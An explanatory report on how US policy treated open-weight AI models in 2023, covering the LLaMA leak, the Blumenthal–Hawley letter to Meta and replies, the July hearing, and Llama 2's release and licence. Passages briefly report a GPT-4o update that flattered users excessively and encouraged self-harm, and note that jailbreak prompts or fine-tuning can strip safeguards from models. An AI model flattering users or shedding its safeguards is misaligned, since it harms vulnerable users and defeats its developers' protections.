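# How United States policy treated open-weight AI models in 2023

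## Open weights and the state of AI policy in early 2023

United States policy on open-weight AI models began to take shape in 2023. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learns in training. That year the White House agreed on voluntary rules of conduct with the companies building the most capable AI systems. Meanwhile, one of those companies, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved from sharing its weights with approved researchers to offering them to the public. Most other leading developers kept the weights of their best models private and let people use those models only over the internet.

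### What weights are

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values called weights, and turns the result back into text. The largest version of LLaMA, Meta's February 2023 model, had 65 billion weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using a vast collection of examples until the output comes close to what the developers want.

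*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the President from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists a model's architecture (the layout of the calculation) and training procedure, along with its weights, among the factors that determine how well it performs. Still, someone who has the weights and a fairly small amount of code to run them has a working model.

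The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file. Fine-tuning, which is further training that alters the weights to change how a finished model behaves, takes much less computing power and skill than training from scratch, and NTIA expects that gap to widen.

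### Three ways of giving access

A developer has many options between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, described six levels of access in a paper dated 5 February 2023, a few weeks before Meta announced LLaMA. Three arrangements matter most in the events of 2023.

The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls. People use the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests and get answers. The developer can log those requests, refuse customers, filter what goes in and out, and quickly replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.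 OpenAI removed the update from its service by restoring the previous version.

In a gated release, the developer gives the weights to applicants it has approved. The developer chooses the first recipients, but after that it has little more control than if it had published the file. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, called gating a downloadable system "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this. Solaiman still counted gating as a real barrier to spread. There was also a recent precedent for such leaks. In 2022 Stability AI let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta's first LLaMA, which was a gated release, leaked within days.

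Anyone can download openly released weights without approval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues were writing. They contrasted the model, which OpenAI had no way to take back, with the GPT-4o episode.

| | Closed service | Gated release | Open download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor use? | The developer | Each recipient sees only its own use; the developer knows whom it approved | Nobody centrally; hosting companies see some of it |
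| Who can withdraw access? | The developer, at any time | The developer can refuse new applicants but cannot delete copies | The developer and download sites can remove the file, but not copies of it |
| Who can update the model? | The developer, for all users at once | The developer can offer a new version; each holder chooses whether to switch | The same as for a gated release |
| Who can change the safeguards? | The developer, though users can try to get round them | Anyone who holds the weights | Anyone who holds the weights |

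Users get around the safeguards on closed models by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives customers another way to weaken the safeguards. The developer can at least respond, for example by screening the data customers submit. NTIA found that such countermeasures do not work reliably once people hold the weights. A content filter that runs alongside a downloaded model is a separate program that the user can switch off.

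Some monitoring of open models is still possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes people who run a model on their own machines from those who rent general cloud computers and those who use a dedicated hosting company. The hosting company knows which model it is running, so a developer could arrange with it to watch for abuse. The developer can't monitor people who run the model on their own machines. That privacy is much of the appeal for a hospital or bank, since its confidential records never leave the building.

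### Why nobody can recall a download

Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their sites, which stops many casual users from finding it. But anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it or share it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent.

Authorities have a little leverage over very large or heavily used models because these tend to run in commercial data centres, which NTIA considers relevant to how well legal takedown requests can work. Developers can also plant identifying marks in a model's weights or output so that investigators can trace a modified version to its source. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such marks are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in closed ones, and a released model is "impossible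 to retract".

A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but, as with a recall, it can't make them. Companies that built products on the old version keep the flaw until they switch.

The permanence of open weights also helps scientists. Developers of closed models regularly retire them, so a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment on last year's model may find that it is no longer available. Kapoor and colleagues count dependable access to a fixed model among the scientific advantages of open weights.

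A restriction on releasing a model's weights works mainly if it comes before the release, but NTIA points out that the evidence for it may appear only afterwards, when people can see what the model does. Officials must therefore choose between waiting for proof, which may come too late, and restricting a model that has real uses before they can show it is harmful. Much of the disagreement over open weights is about which mistake people would rather risk.

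It also matters how much risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing sources, such as web search, already make possible. Researchers call this the marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed it. Developers certainly lose control of a model once they release its weights, but how much harm follows was mostly a matter of judgement in 2023 and for some time after.

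### "Open source" and "open-weight"

In 2023 most people called downloadable models "open source". According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the phrase covered both models published with their code and training data and models for which people could download little more than the weights. Reporters, including Robison (2023) in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, used it for Meta's Llama 2 in July. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) used it throughout their June letter to Meta and wrote "model weights" only once, in a question about how many researchers Meta had approved to receive them.

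Among programmers, "open source" has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires that a licence not discriminate against any person, group or field of activity. Meta's licence for Llama 2 restricts some commercial users and forbids some purposes, so the Initiative rejected the label in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* and asked Meta to correct it.

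Licences are only part of the problem, because open source software also comes with its source code, the form in which a programmer would change it, whereas weights are closer to the finished product. Without the training code and a good account of the data, outsiders can adapt a model but cannot rebuild it or find out where a bias came from. In 2023 there was no settled definition of "open source" AI. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published one (SiliconANGLE, 2024) that requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, though developers may withhold data that they cannot legally share. Some critics thought this too lenient and wanted all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Pythia and OLMo, two models from non-profit research groups, among those that passed a trial of the definition, and Llama 2 among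 those that failed.

"Open-weight" is the better term for discussing risk. A licence that bans fraud does not stop a fraudster who ignores it, and keeping the training data secret does not help a developer recall weights it has already released. The distinction between open-weight and open source matters more when assessing benefits. Advocates of open models often borrowed their arguments from open source software, which anyone can fully inspect and repair, but weights alone provide only part of that benefit.

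White House staff used more precise terms than most. Their fact sheet announcing the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made on 21 July 2023 refers to "model weights" and never to "open source". President Biden's October executive order likewise refers to models whose weights are "widely available".

### Washington and Meta in the spring of 2023

Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models. The administration had issued two sets of voluntary guidance, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous autumn and the AI Risk Management Framework. In April four enforcement agencies announced that they would use existing law against AI products that discriminate or defraud, CyberScoop reported. Those laws could apply to someone who misused a model, but they gave no agency authority over whether a company published one.

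Most of the initiative came from the White House. According to Fortune (2023), by June the office of Jeff Zients, the President's chief of staff, was preparing federal actions on AI, and top officials were meeting about AI two or three times a week.

In the Senate, the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law heard testimony in May from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, approached AI as a security issue. In April he wrote to the heads of ten companies, including Meta, and said that "some level of regulation is necessary", according to Reuters' *US senator urges AI company CEOs to take steps to address risks* (2023).

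On 4 May, eight days after Warner's letters, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not there. The White House (2023) readout described the guests as the heads of "four American companies at the forefront of AI innovation", and a senior official had used nearly the same words on a call with reporters the evening before. Neither the official nor the reporters mentioned Meta on that call. An administration official explained Meta's absence to CNN by saying the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side", a comment repeated in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited* (Mollman, 2023).

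By that measure the choice made sense, because Meta had no chatbot to compare with ChatGPT and its chief technology officer was promising commercial products by December. But it was a poor measure of influence, because LLaMA was spreading as a file and not as a product. Nothing in the official's explanation suggests that the leak kept Meta out. Still, the choice meant that the administration held its first meeting of this kind with four companies that offered their leading models as closed services, and told them to make sure their products were safe before release. A company can keep correcting a closed model after release, but it has few chances to correct an open one once people have downloaded it.

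Eleven weeks later, Meta joined six other companies at the White House for the July commitments.

### Main events, February to October 2023

- **February:** Meta announces LLaMA and offers the weights to approved researchers.
- **March:** LLaMA's weights circulate on BitTorrent.
- **26 April:** Warner writes to ten AI companies about security.
- **4 May:** Harris meets the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.
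- **16 May:** Altman testifies before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee.
- **6 June:** Blumenthal and Hawley write to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak.
- **18 July:** Meta releases Llama 2.
- **21 July:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make the July commitments.
- **24 July:** Warner urges the administration to build on them.
- **16 August:** Warner asks companies, including Meta, to go further than they promised in July.
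- **12 September:** Eight more companies accept a revised text, the September commitments.
- **13 September:** Zuckerberg attends a closed Senate meeting on AI legislation, along with Altman and Elon Musk.
- **30 October:** Biden signs the executive order on AI.

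## The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter to Meta

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a tool for researchers who could not afford to train a large language model themselves. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), few outsiders could study such models properly, which was holding back work on bias, toxic output and false statements.

### What LLaMA was

LLaMA was a family of models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, or parameters. Meta trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other two on a trillion. Two thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 15% from C4, a filtered collection of web text. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. In *LLaMA*, the paper that came with the announcement, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues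 (2023) pointed out that all of this data was publicly available, whereas many leading models relied on private or undocumented data.

The 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA did better than GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model more than ten times as large, on most of the tests in the paper, and it could run on a single graphics processor. The largest LLaMA performed about as well as the best models that Google and DeepMind had described in published papers, but did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Touvron and colleagues suspected that this was because their training data included too few books and academic papers.

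| Model | Weights (billions) | MMLU score | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 33.6% | Open download |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 43.9% | Closed |
| LLaMA 13B | 13 | 46.9% | Gated |
| LLaMA 65B | 65 | 63.4% | Gated |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 | 67.5% | Closed |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 | 69.3% | Closed |

Meta had also not fine-tuned LLaMA to hold a conversation or refuse harmful requests. The model continued whatever text a user typed, so someone who wanted an explanation of relativity would get better results by typing the opening words of one than by asking a question.

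### From application form to BitTorrent

Researchers applied for the weights through a form linked from the paper. Meta accepted applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial research laboratories, and decided on them case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use. It is hard to judge how strictly Meta vetted applicants. According to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, applicants gave an email address and Meta vetted them before they could download the files.

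On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with those Meta was distributing and told reporters they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who had earlier assembled one of the book collections in LLaMA's training data, described what came next in an interview transcript that he published under his username, shawwn (2023). While downloading the torrent, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working link to Meta's servers. Meta sent such links to approved applicants, and whoever made the torrent had apparently left theirs in it by mistake. Presser shared the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes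 after he started work on a replacement, he had copied the weights to a commercial storage service. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded them from there.

Presser inferred that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and thought Meta could identify the person by matching the link against its records. His inference fits the way Meta gave out access. Meta would not discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge. Its statement to Vice, quoted in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that Meta also said it would continue open research.

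Meta tried to contain the spread. On 20 March, more than two weeks after the torrent appeared, a contractor acting for the company sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's download tool. Other users had made so many copies of the tool that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, according to its published copy of the notice (Meta, 2023).

### What people built

Alpaca, the best-known early project built on LLaMA, had no obvious connection to the leak. A Stanford group published it on 13 March as a version of the smallest LLaMA model, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) took 175 sample tasks that people had written for an earlier project, had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more examples in the same style for under $500, and trained LLaMA on the results in three hours for less than $100. Five of the students then compared Alpaca's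 answers with the OpenAI model's without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, the students were judging their own work, and they acknowledged its limits, but it suggested that a few hundred dollars could turn LLaMA into something like a commercial chatbot.

The Stanford group followed Meta's ban on commercial use and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. Hobbyists could run the leaked files without asking Meta. Willison recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that by 11 March a free program called llama.cpp could run a compressed copy of the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, at ten seconds per token. On 13 March someone ran it on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later another user reached one second per token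 on an older phone. In the first days after the leak, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI had told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint on using LLaMA. Hardware still prevented most people from running the largest version.

Extremists on 4chan altered LLaMA to produce antisemitic propaganda. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremism and technology, reproduced screenshots of their chatbots claiming that Jews control information and seek world domination. The screenshots are good evidence that anonymous users could alter the model to suit themselves, but they don't show whether anyone outside the board saw the output or was persuaded by it.

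Moussa Doumbouya, a Stanford researcher, got Alpaca's public demonstration to explain how to dispose of a body and to praise Hitler's views. He told colleagues privately that distributing the system would be like leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Stanford took the demonstration down. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the project, attributed the decision to growing concern about misuse, while the group cites hosting costs and inadequate content filters on its web page.

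People already disagreed about how much harm to expect. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that slightly weaker models had been available for years and that propaganda was already cheap to produce. They did take seriously the danger that a model could hold a personal conversation with each victim, which they thought probably mattered more for fraud and disinformation than making messages cheaper to write.

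### The case the senators made

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June, three months after the leak. Their letter is more balanced than its reputation suggests. They wrote that access to a full model allows research and testing that closed systems such as GPT-4 make difficult, and that a larger community can find and fix more flaws. They also worried that concentrating expertise in a few companies could entrench the firms that already dominate.

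The senators argued mainly that openness makes abuse harder to stop after a model is released. A company that runs a closed model can update it when people abuse it, they argued, "at least at this stage" of the technology, while an open model stays available to criminals permanently. They gave the example of Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make sexual images of real women. They acknowledged that criminals had also used ChatGPT, a closed service, for malware, phishing and fraud.

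This part of the letter misstates a statistic. The senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women "96% of the time", but the headline of the article they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

The senators then compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. ChatGPT, they wrote, refuses to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, while LLaMA writes it. They reported that LLaMA would also give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The senators did not say which size of LLaMA they meant or how the test was run.

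The result is believable, but it compares ChatGPT, a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests, with LLaMA, which Meta had not trained to refuse anything. Adding refusals would have stopped casual users but done much less against a determined fraudster, who could fine-tune the model again. Going by Stanford's bill, this might have cost around $100 for the smallest version. The example is also weak evidence of added harm, because most people could write the note themselves in a few minutes. Evidence that LLaMA could keep up the deception over a long exchange with the parent would have been more worrying.

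The senators' most serious charge was that Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread. They put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had linked open models to the company's commercial success. LeCun had told the New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one". The senators implied that Meta did not much mind losing control of the weights.

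Good evidence supports the claim that Meta should have foreseen a leak, though the speed of the leak was more surprising. Solaiman had written weeks before the release that restricting access to a downloadable system was unreliable, and Stable Diffusion had already leaked from a limited release. Meta could reply that it had shared earlier language models with researchers in the same way, and Vice called the LLaMA leak the first of a major technology company's proprietary model.

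The suggestion that Meta welcomed the leak is weaker. Meta cut off the download link and sent copyright notices, which would be odd if it wanted the files to spread. It did eventually benefit, but that doesn't show that it planned the leak. Fortune (2024) reported that the leaked model caught on with developers because it was free and close to the best available, and LeCun was among those who then pushed for a wide release of its successor, Llama 2.

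### Checking the letter against Meta's documents

The senators wrote that in LLaMA's paper and model card, Meta appeared "not to have even considered the ethical implication of its public release". A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, data and limits. The copy in Hugging Face's *LLaMA Model Card* has a section headed "Ethical considerations", where Meta warned that the training data contained offensive and biased material, that the model would probably reproduce it, and that nobody should use LLaMA to inform decisions about "matters central to human life". Elsewhere in the card, Meta stated that it had not trained the model with human feedback, so users should expect toxic or false output, and that anyone building a product on LLaMA needed to assess the risks first.

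The paper has a whole section on bias, toxicity and misinformation, with four sets of tests.

- **Toxic language.** The researchers had each model complete about 100,000 prompts and used an automatic service to score the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. The largest model scored 0.128. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful answer, its score went up, to 0.141.
- **Stereotypes.** Given pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, LLaMA favoured the stereotype 66.6% of the time, against 67.2% for GPT-3. Its worst category was sexual orientation, at 81%, followed by religion at 79%.
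- **Gender and occupation.** The largest model made more mistakes in working out whom a pronoun referred to when the person's job was one that the other gender more often holds.
- **Truthfulness.** On questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, the largest model answered truthfully 57% of the time. GPT-3 managed 28%.

Touvron and colleagues added that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". So if the senators meant that Meta had ignored ethics, they were wrong, and they partly conceded this by mentioning Meta's "technical measurements of bias".

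But the senators' sentence was about the ethics of the release, and on that they had a point. All four tests measure what goes wrong when an ordinary user types something in, not how much LLaMA helps someone who wants to commit fraud or write malware. Neither document evaluates the decision to hand out the weights or considers what would happen if an approved researcher passed them on. Meta came closest in its announcement, which said it was restricting access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". That shows that somebody had thought about misuse, but not how carefully. The senators suspected that Meta had not carried out a private risk assessment, and it is impossible to tell from what Meta published whether they were right.

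The senators compared all this unfavourably with what OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 did describe the model's dangers in far more detail, but it came out in March, so Meta could not have followed its example when it released LLaMA in February.

The senators also wrote that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in "its size and sophistication". They were right that it was more sophisticated, since it scored higher than GPT-NeoX on the MMLU exam, but they were wrong about its size. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers published in 2022, had about 175 billion weights, well over twice as many as the largest LLaMA.

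### The nine questions

Blumenthal and Hawley asked for answers by 15 June. Their nine numbered questions, some with several parts, fall into four groups.

| Subject | Questions | What the senators wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to release | 1, 3, 5 | Whether Meta assessed the risk of a leak, how many researchers it approved and by what criteria, whom it consulted, what it did in training to prevent abuse, and whether it considered offering access through an API or on its own computers |
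| The response to the leak | 2, 4 | What Meta did to limit the damage and track misuse, including any takedown notices, and whether it changed its policies |
| Future releases | 6, 7 | Whether Meta had rules for withholding a model, how it weighs risks before a release, and whether it would publish its reasoning as OpenAI had for GPT-4 |
| Personal data | 8, 9 | Whether Meta trained LLaMA on anything from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users, and when it uses their data for AI research |

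Most of the senators' questions were about the LLaMA release. In question 6, they asked more broadly whether Meta had policies for withholding a model from the public, for example because it was "highly capable of performing particular tasks" or because of its number of parameters.

They suggested two tests, a size limit and a capability limit. A size limit is easy to apply because anyone can count weights, but it can block a weaker model and allow a stronger one. A rule against releasing models above 100 billion weights would have blocked a copy of GPT-3 but allowed the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, which did better on most tests. A capability limit more directly addresses what people fear, but somebody has to decide which capabilities count and measure them before release. Meta's published tests would have been little use for that, since they covered bias and general knowledge. Neither limit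 would have stopped the leak unless the company also kept the weights secure, a subject the July commitments addressed six weeks later.

### What the letter could compel

The two senators' letter to Meta had no legal force by itself. Meta had no legal duty to reply and could let the 15 June deadline pass without penalty. To force the company to produce documents, the senators would have needed a subpoena, which requires the authority of a committee. They also had no power to order Meta to withdraw LLaMA or hold back its next model. They did remind Zuckerberg that Meta was under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can enforce that settlement, but individual senators cannot order it to do so.

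A letter still has some force because it puts questions on the public record, and a subcommittee chair can repeat them to a witness under oath. Knowingly giving false information to a congressional inquiry can be a crime even when the answer is voluntary, so a company has reason to answer carefully or not at all.

No public reply from Meta to the nine questions has turned up, though the company may have answered privately. In the week of the letter, Zuckerberg declined to comment to reporters but told a company meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach to AI research", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

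### The replies from supporters of open models

VentureBeat collected several angry responses to the letter. Adam Thierer, who studies innovation policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused the senators of a "politics of intimidation". He called the letter a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else", and predicted that lawmakers would go on to pressure the companies that host open models, as a way to regulate open source without passing a law.

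The tone of the letter partly supports Thierer's view. The senators mentioned possible legislation and the consent decree, and they wrote as if they had already reached a verdict on Meta's conduct. But they also praised open models at some length and proposed no ban. If the senators meant to frighten Meta, they failed, because it released Llama 2 to the public six weeks later. Thierer's worry is strongest for start-ups without Meta's lawyers, which might have reacted differently. The senators asked nothing of the hosting companies GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub acted against 403 repositories because of a copyright notice from Meta.

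Others suspected OpenAI was involved. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, which makes tools for training models, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber of the University of California, Berkeley, compared the episode to Microsoft's attacks on the Linux operating system. He thought Microsoft was "running scared" and acting through OpenAI.

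Competitors did have a commercial motive. That spring, a Google engineer had warned colleagues in a leaked memo that open models like LLaMA could cost Google and OpenAI their lead. But neither Falcon nor Weber offered evidence that a competitor had influenced the letter, and it would be strange for OpenAI to have requested the passage on entrenched technology firms.

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, wanted rules and norms for everyone who develops large models, and accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But Manning considered its release "not an unacceptable risk", because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and, in Manning's view, not dramatically bigger than earlier open ones. Manning preferred to regulate what people do with the technology. Manning's strongest point is the comparison with closed models,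 since anyone could already use a more capable chatbot through a website. The comparison with earlier open models is less convincing, because LLaMA had about three times as many weights as GPT-NeoX and scored nearly twice as high on the MMLU exam.

Manning also pointed to Falcon (unrelated to William Falcon), a model from a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. It was better than LLaMA and anyone could download it, so Manning thought LLaMA's release had made little difference to how fast such models spread. William Falcon asked what Washington could do about it: "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?" The Falcon model shows that a rule binding only American companies could achieve little once foreign laboratories publish comparable models. It does not show that the leak was harmless at the time, because the model came out after LLaMA had leaked.

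Vipul Ved Prakash ran Together, a company whose RedPajama project was rebuilding LLaMA's training data for others to use. Prakash, who had worked on anti-spam systems, dismissed the senators' concern about spam because spammers have much cheaper ways to write their messages. His argument is persuasive for bulk spam, but it does not address the senators' example of the fake son, where the fraud depends on a message tailored to one victim. Presser, who was delighted with the leak, had imagined a similar fraud in March, in which a model telephones grandparents all day to trick them into giving up their bank details. He expected the benefits to outweigh such abuses by at least ten to one, but gave no basis for the figure.

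Prakash's complaint that there was "little to zero" evidence of harm to society was better founded. For LLaMA itself, the senators could cite automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the quick shutdown of the Alpaca demonstration. But three months is a short time for evidence of fraud to build up, and victims rarely learn which program wrote the message that fooled them. The limited evidence in June 2023 is consistent with LLaMA having done almost no harm, or with it having done harm that nobody had traced.

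### The hearing of 25 July

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee returned to the subject on 25 July, a week after Meta released Llama 2 and four days after the July commitments. The witnesses, none of them from Meta, were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

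Blumenthal weighed benefits against risks, as he had in the letter, saying that access helps research but open models "can create risks just because they are open". Amodei went further, saying that the scaling of open-source models was heading down "a very dangerous path". He told the senators that a developer who releases a model in an uncontrolled way can no longer step in because "it is entirely out of your hands". These quotations come from *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, a press release from the senator's office that includes only selected remarks.

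Amodei had a commercial interest in the answer, because Anthropic sold access to closed models that competed with free ones. His point about control is still correct, and Meta's failure to get LLaMA back is an example. He was also talking about where larger models would lead, which Manning's defence of LLaMA did not address, so the two views are compatible.

The official hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I*, includes a newspaper article that Hawley submitted about the heavy toll that cleaning up ChatGPT took on human workers. This does not suggest that he was trying to help OpenAI.

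Bengio came closest to answering the senators' sixth question. He wanted the government to define which models need careful evaluation before release, and he expected that definition to "keep moving" as the technology advanced, which a fixed threshold for the number of weights would not do.

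## Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter and three days before the company joined six others in making the July commitments. The senators had asked how Meta lost control of an earlier model it had meant only for researchers. This time Meta deliberately gave the weights away, to businesses as well as researchers.

### The models

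Llama 2 came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2*, the paper that came with the release, that Meta trained each size on 2 trillion tokens from public online sources, 40% more than it had used for LLaMA. About 90% of the text was English. Meta left out some sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. It also said it used no data from its own products, which for Llama 2 answered the senators' question about users' personal data.

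Training the largest version of Llama 2 took 1.7 million hours of graphics-processor time, or almost 200 years on a single processor. Anyone who downloaded the finished model could use it without repeating that training.

Meta published each size in two versions. The base version, like LLaMA, continues whatever text it receives. Meta fine-tuned the other, Llama 2-Chat, to hold a conversation. It first trained the model on sample answers written by people, then asked people to compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. Meta used those choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and adjusted the chat model until its answers scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. CIO Dive reported that Meta used more than a million human annotations.

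The largest Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, up from 63.4% for the largest LLaMA. The paper compares it with leading closed models:

| Test | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | PaLM 2 (Google) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: general knowledge | 68.9% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K: school maths problems | 56.8% | 57.1% | 80.7% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval: short programs | 29.9% | 48.1% | not given | 67.0% |

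Llama 2 roughly matched GPT-3.5, except in programming, but was well behind GPT-4. The gap with GPT-4 became important three days later with the July commitments, which covered only the most capable models.

Meta also had people compare Llama 2-Chat's answers with ChatGPT's on about 4,000 prompts, and they rated the two about equal. The prompts included no programming or reasoning tasks, and the scores above suggest that programming would have hurt Llama 2. Still, *Llama 2*, an assessment published the same week in the newsletter Interconnects, also put the chat models at ChatGPT's level. Touvron and colleagues had written that no earlier open model could replace a finished product like ChatGPT, because fine-tuning was expensive and companies seldom explained how they did it. With Llama 2-Chat, Meta had paid for the fine-tuning and published the result.

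### Microsoft's part

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the release at a Microsoft conference. Meta (2023) named Microsoft its "preferred partner" for Llama 2, which developers could run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, or on their own Windows computers. Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face offered it too.

Microsoft had also invested at least $10 billion in OpenAI, as Confino (2023) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*. In June, some of LLaMA's defenders had voiced the suspicion that Microsoft was working through OpenAI to suppress open models. Microsoft's help in distributing Llama 2 six weeks later complicates that suspicion. Microsoft could earn money by selling computing for whichever model its customers chose, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta expected cloud companies that hosted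 Llama 2 to pay it.

Hosting also made some safeguards practical, such as Microsoft's content filters, which Azure customers could use with Llama 2. Meta gave people who ran the model on their own machines sample code for filtering its inputs and outputs.

### Why Llama 2 could not leak

Meta had considered applications for the first LLaMA case by case, and it now disclosed that it had received more than 100,000. The senators had asked how many researchers it approved, which this figure does not show. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, had described the vetting as apparently "minimal", and it is hard to see how Meta could have vetted so many applicants thoroughly.

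Llama 2's download page still asked people to give Meta their contact details and accept a licence. But the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allowed anyone with a copy to pass it on, provided they included the licence and a short copyright notice. People could therefore get the model legitimately without filling in the form, so Meta had given up most of its control over who received it, along with the legal argument behind its March copyright complaint to GitHub.

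### The licence

Llama 2's licence let people use, copy, modify and distribute the model worldwide for free. Unlike LLaMA's licence, it allowed commercial use, but Meta attached several conditions.

A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence to use Llama 2, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Meta counted users only in the calendar month before the release, so the clause applied to companies that were already that large but not to start-ups that passed 700 million later. Robison of Fortune noted that Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users that year and that a research firm expected TikTok to have 834 million. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at Gartner, told Robison that Meta seemed to want the model to be widely used, but not by its large competitors.

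Another condition barred people from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, except one derived from Llama 2. For example, they could not use Llama 2's text to improve a rival's model the way the Stanford group had used an OpenAI model's text to make Alpaca.

Users also had to follow an acceptable use policy that banned violence, terrorism, weapons development, military use, malware, spam, fraud and disinformation. It also banned impersonating someone without consent, which covers the senators' example of a note from someone pretending to be the recipient's son. People who built products on Llama 2 had to tell their users about any known dangers.

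Meta licensed Llama 2 "as is" and accepted no liability for what people did with it. If someone sued Meta over a user's conduct, the licence made that user responsible for the claim. A user who sued Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringed their intellectual property would lose the licence.

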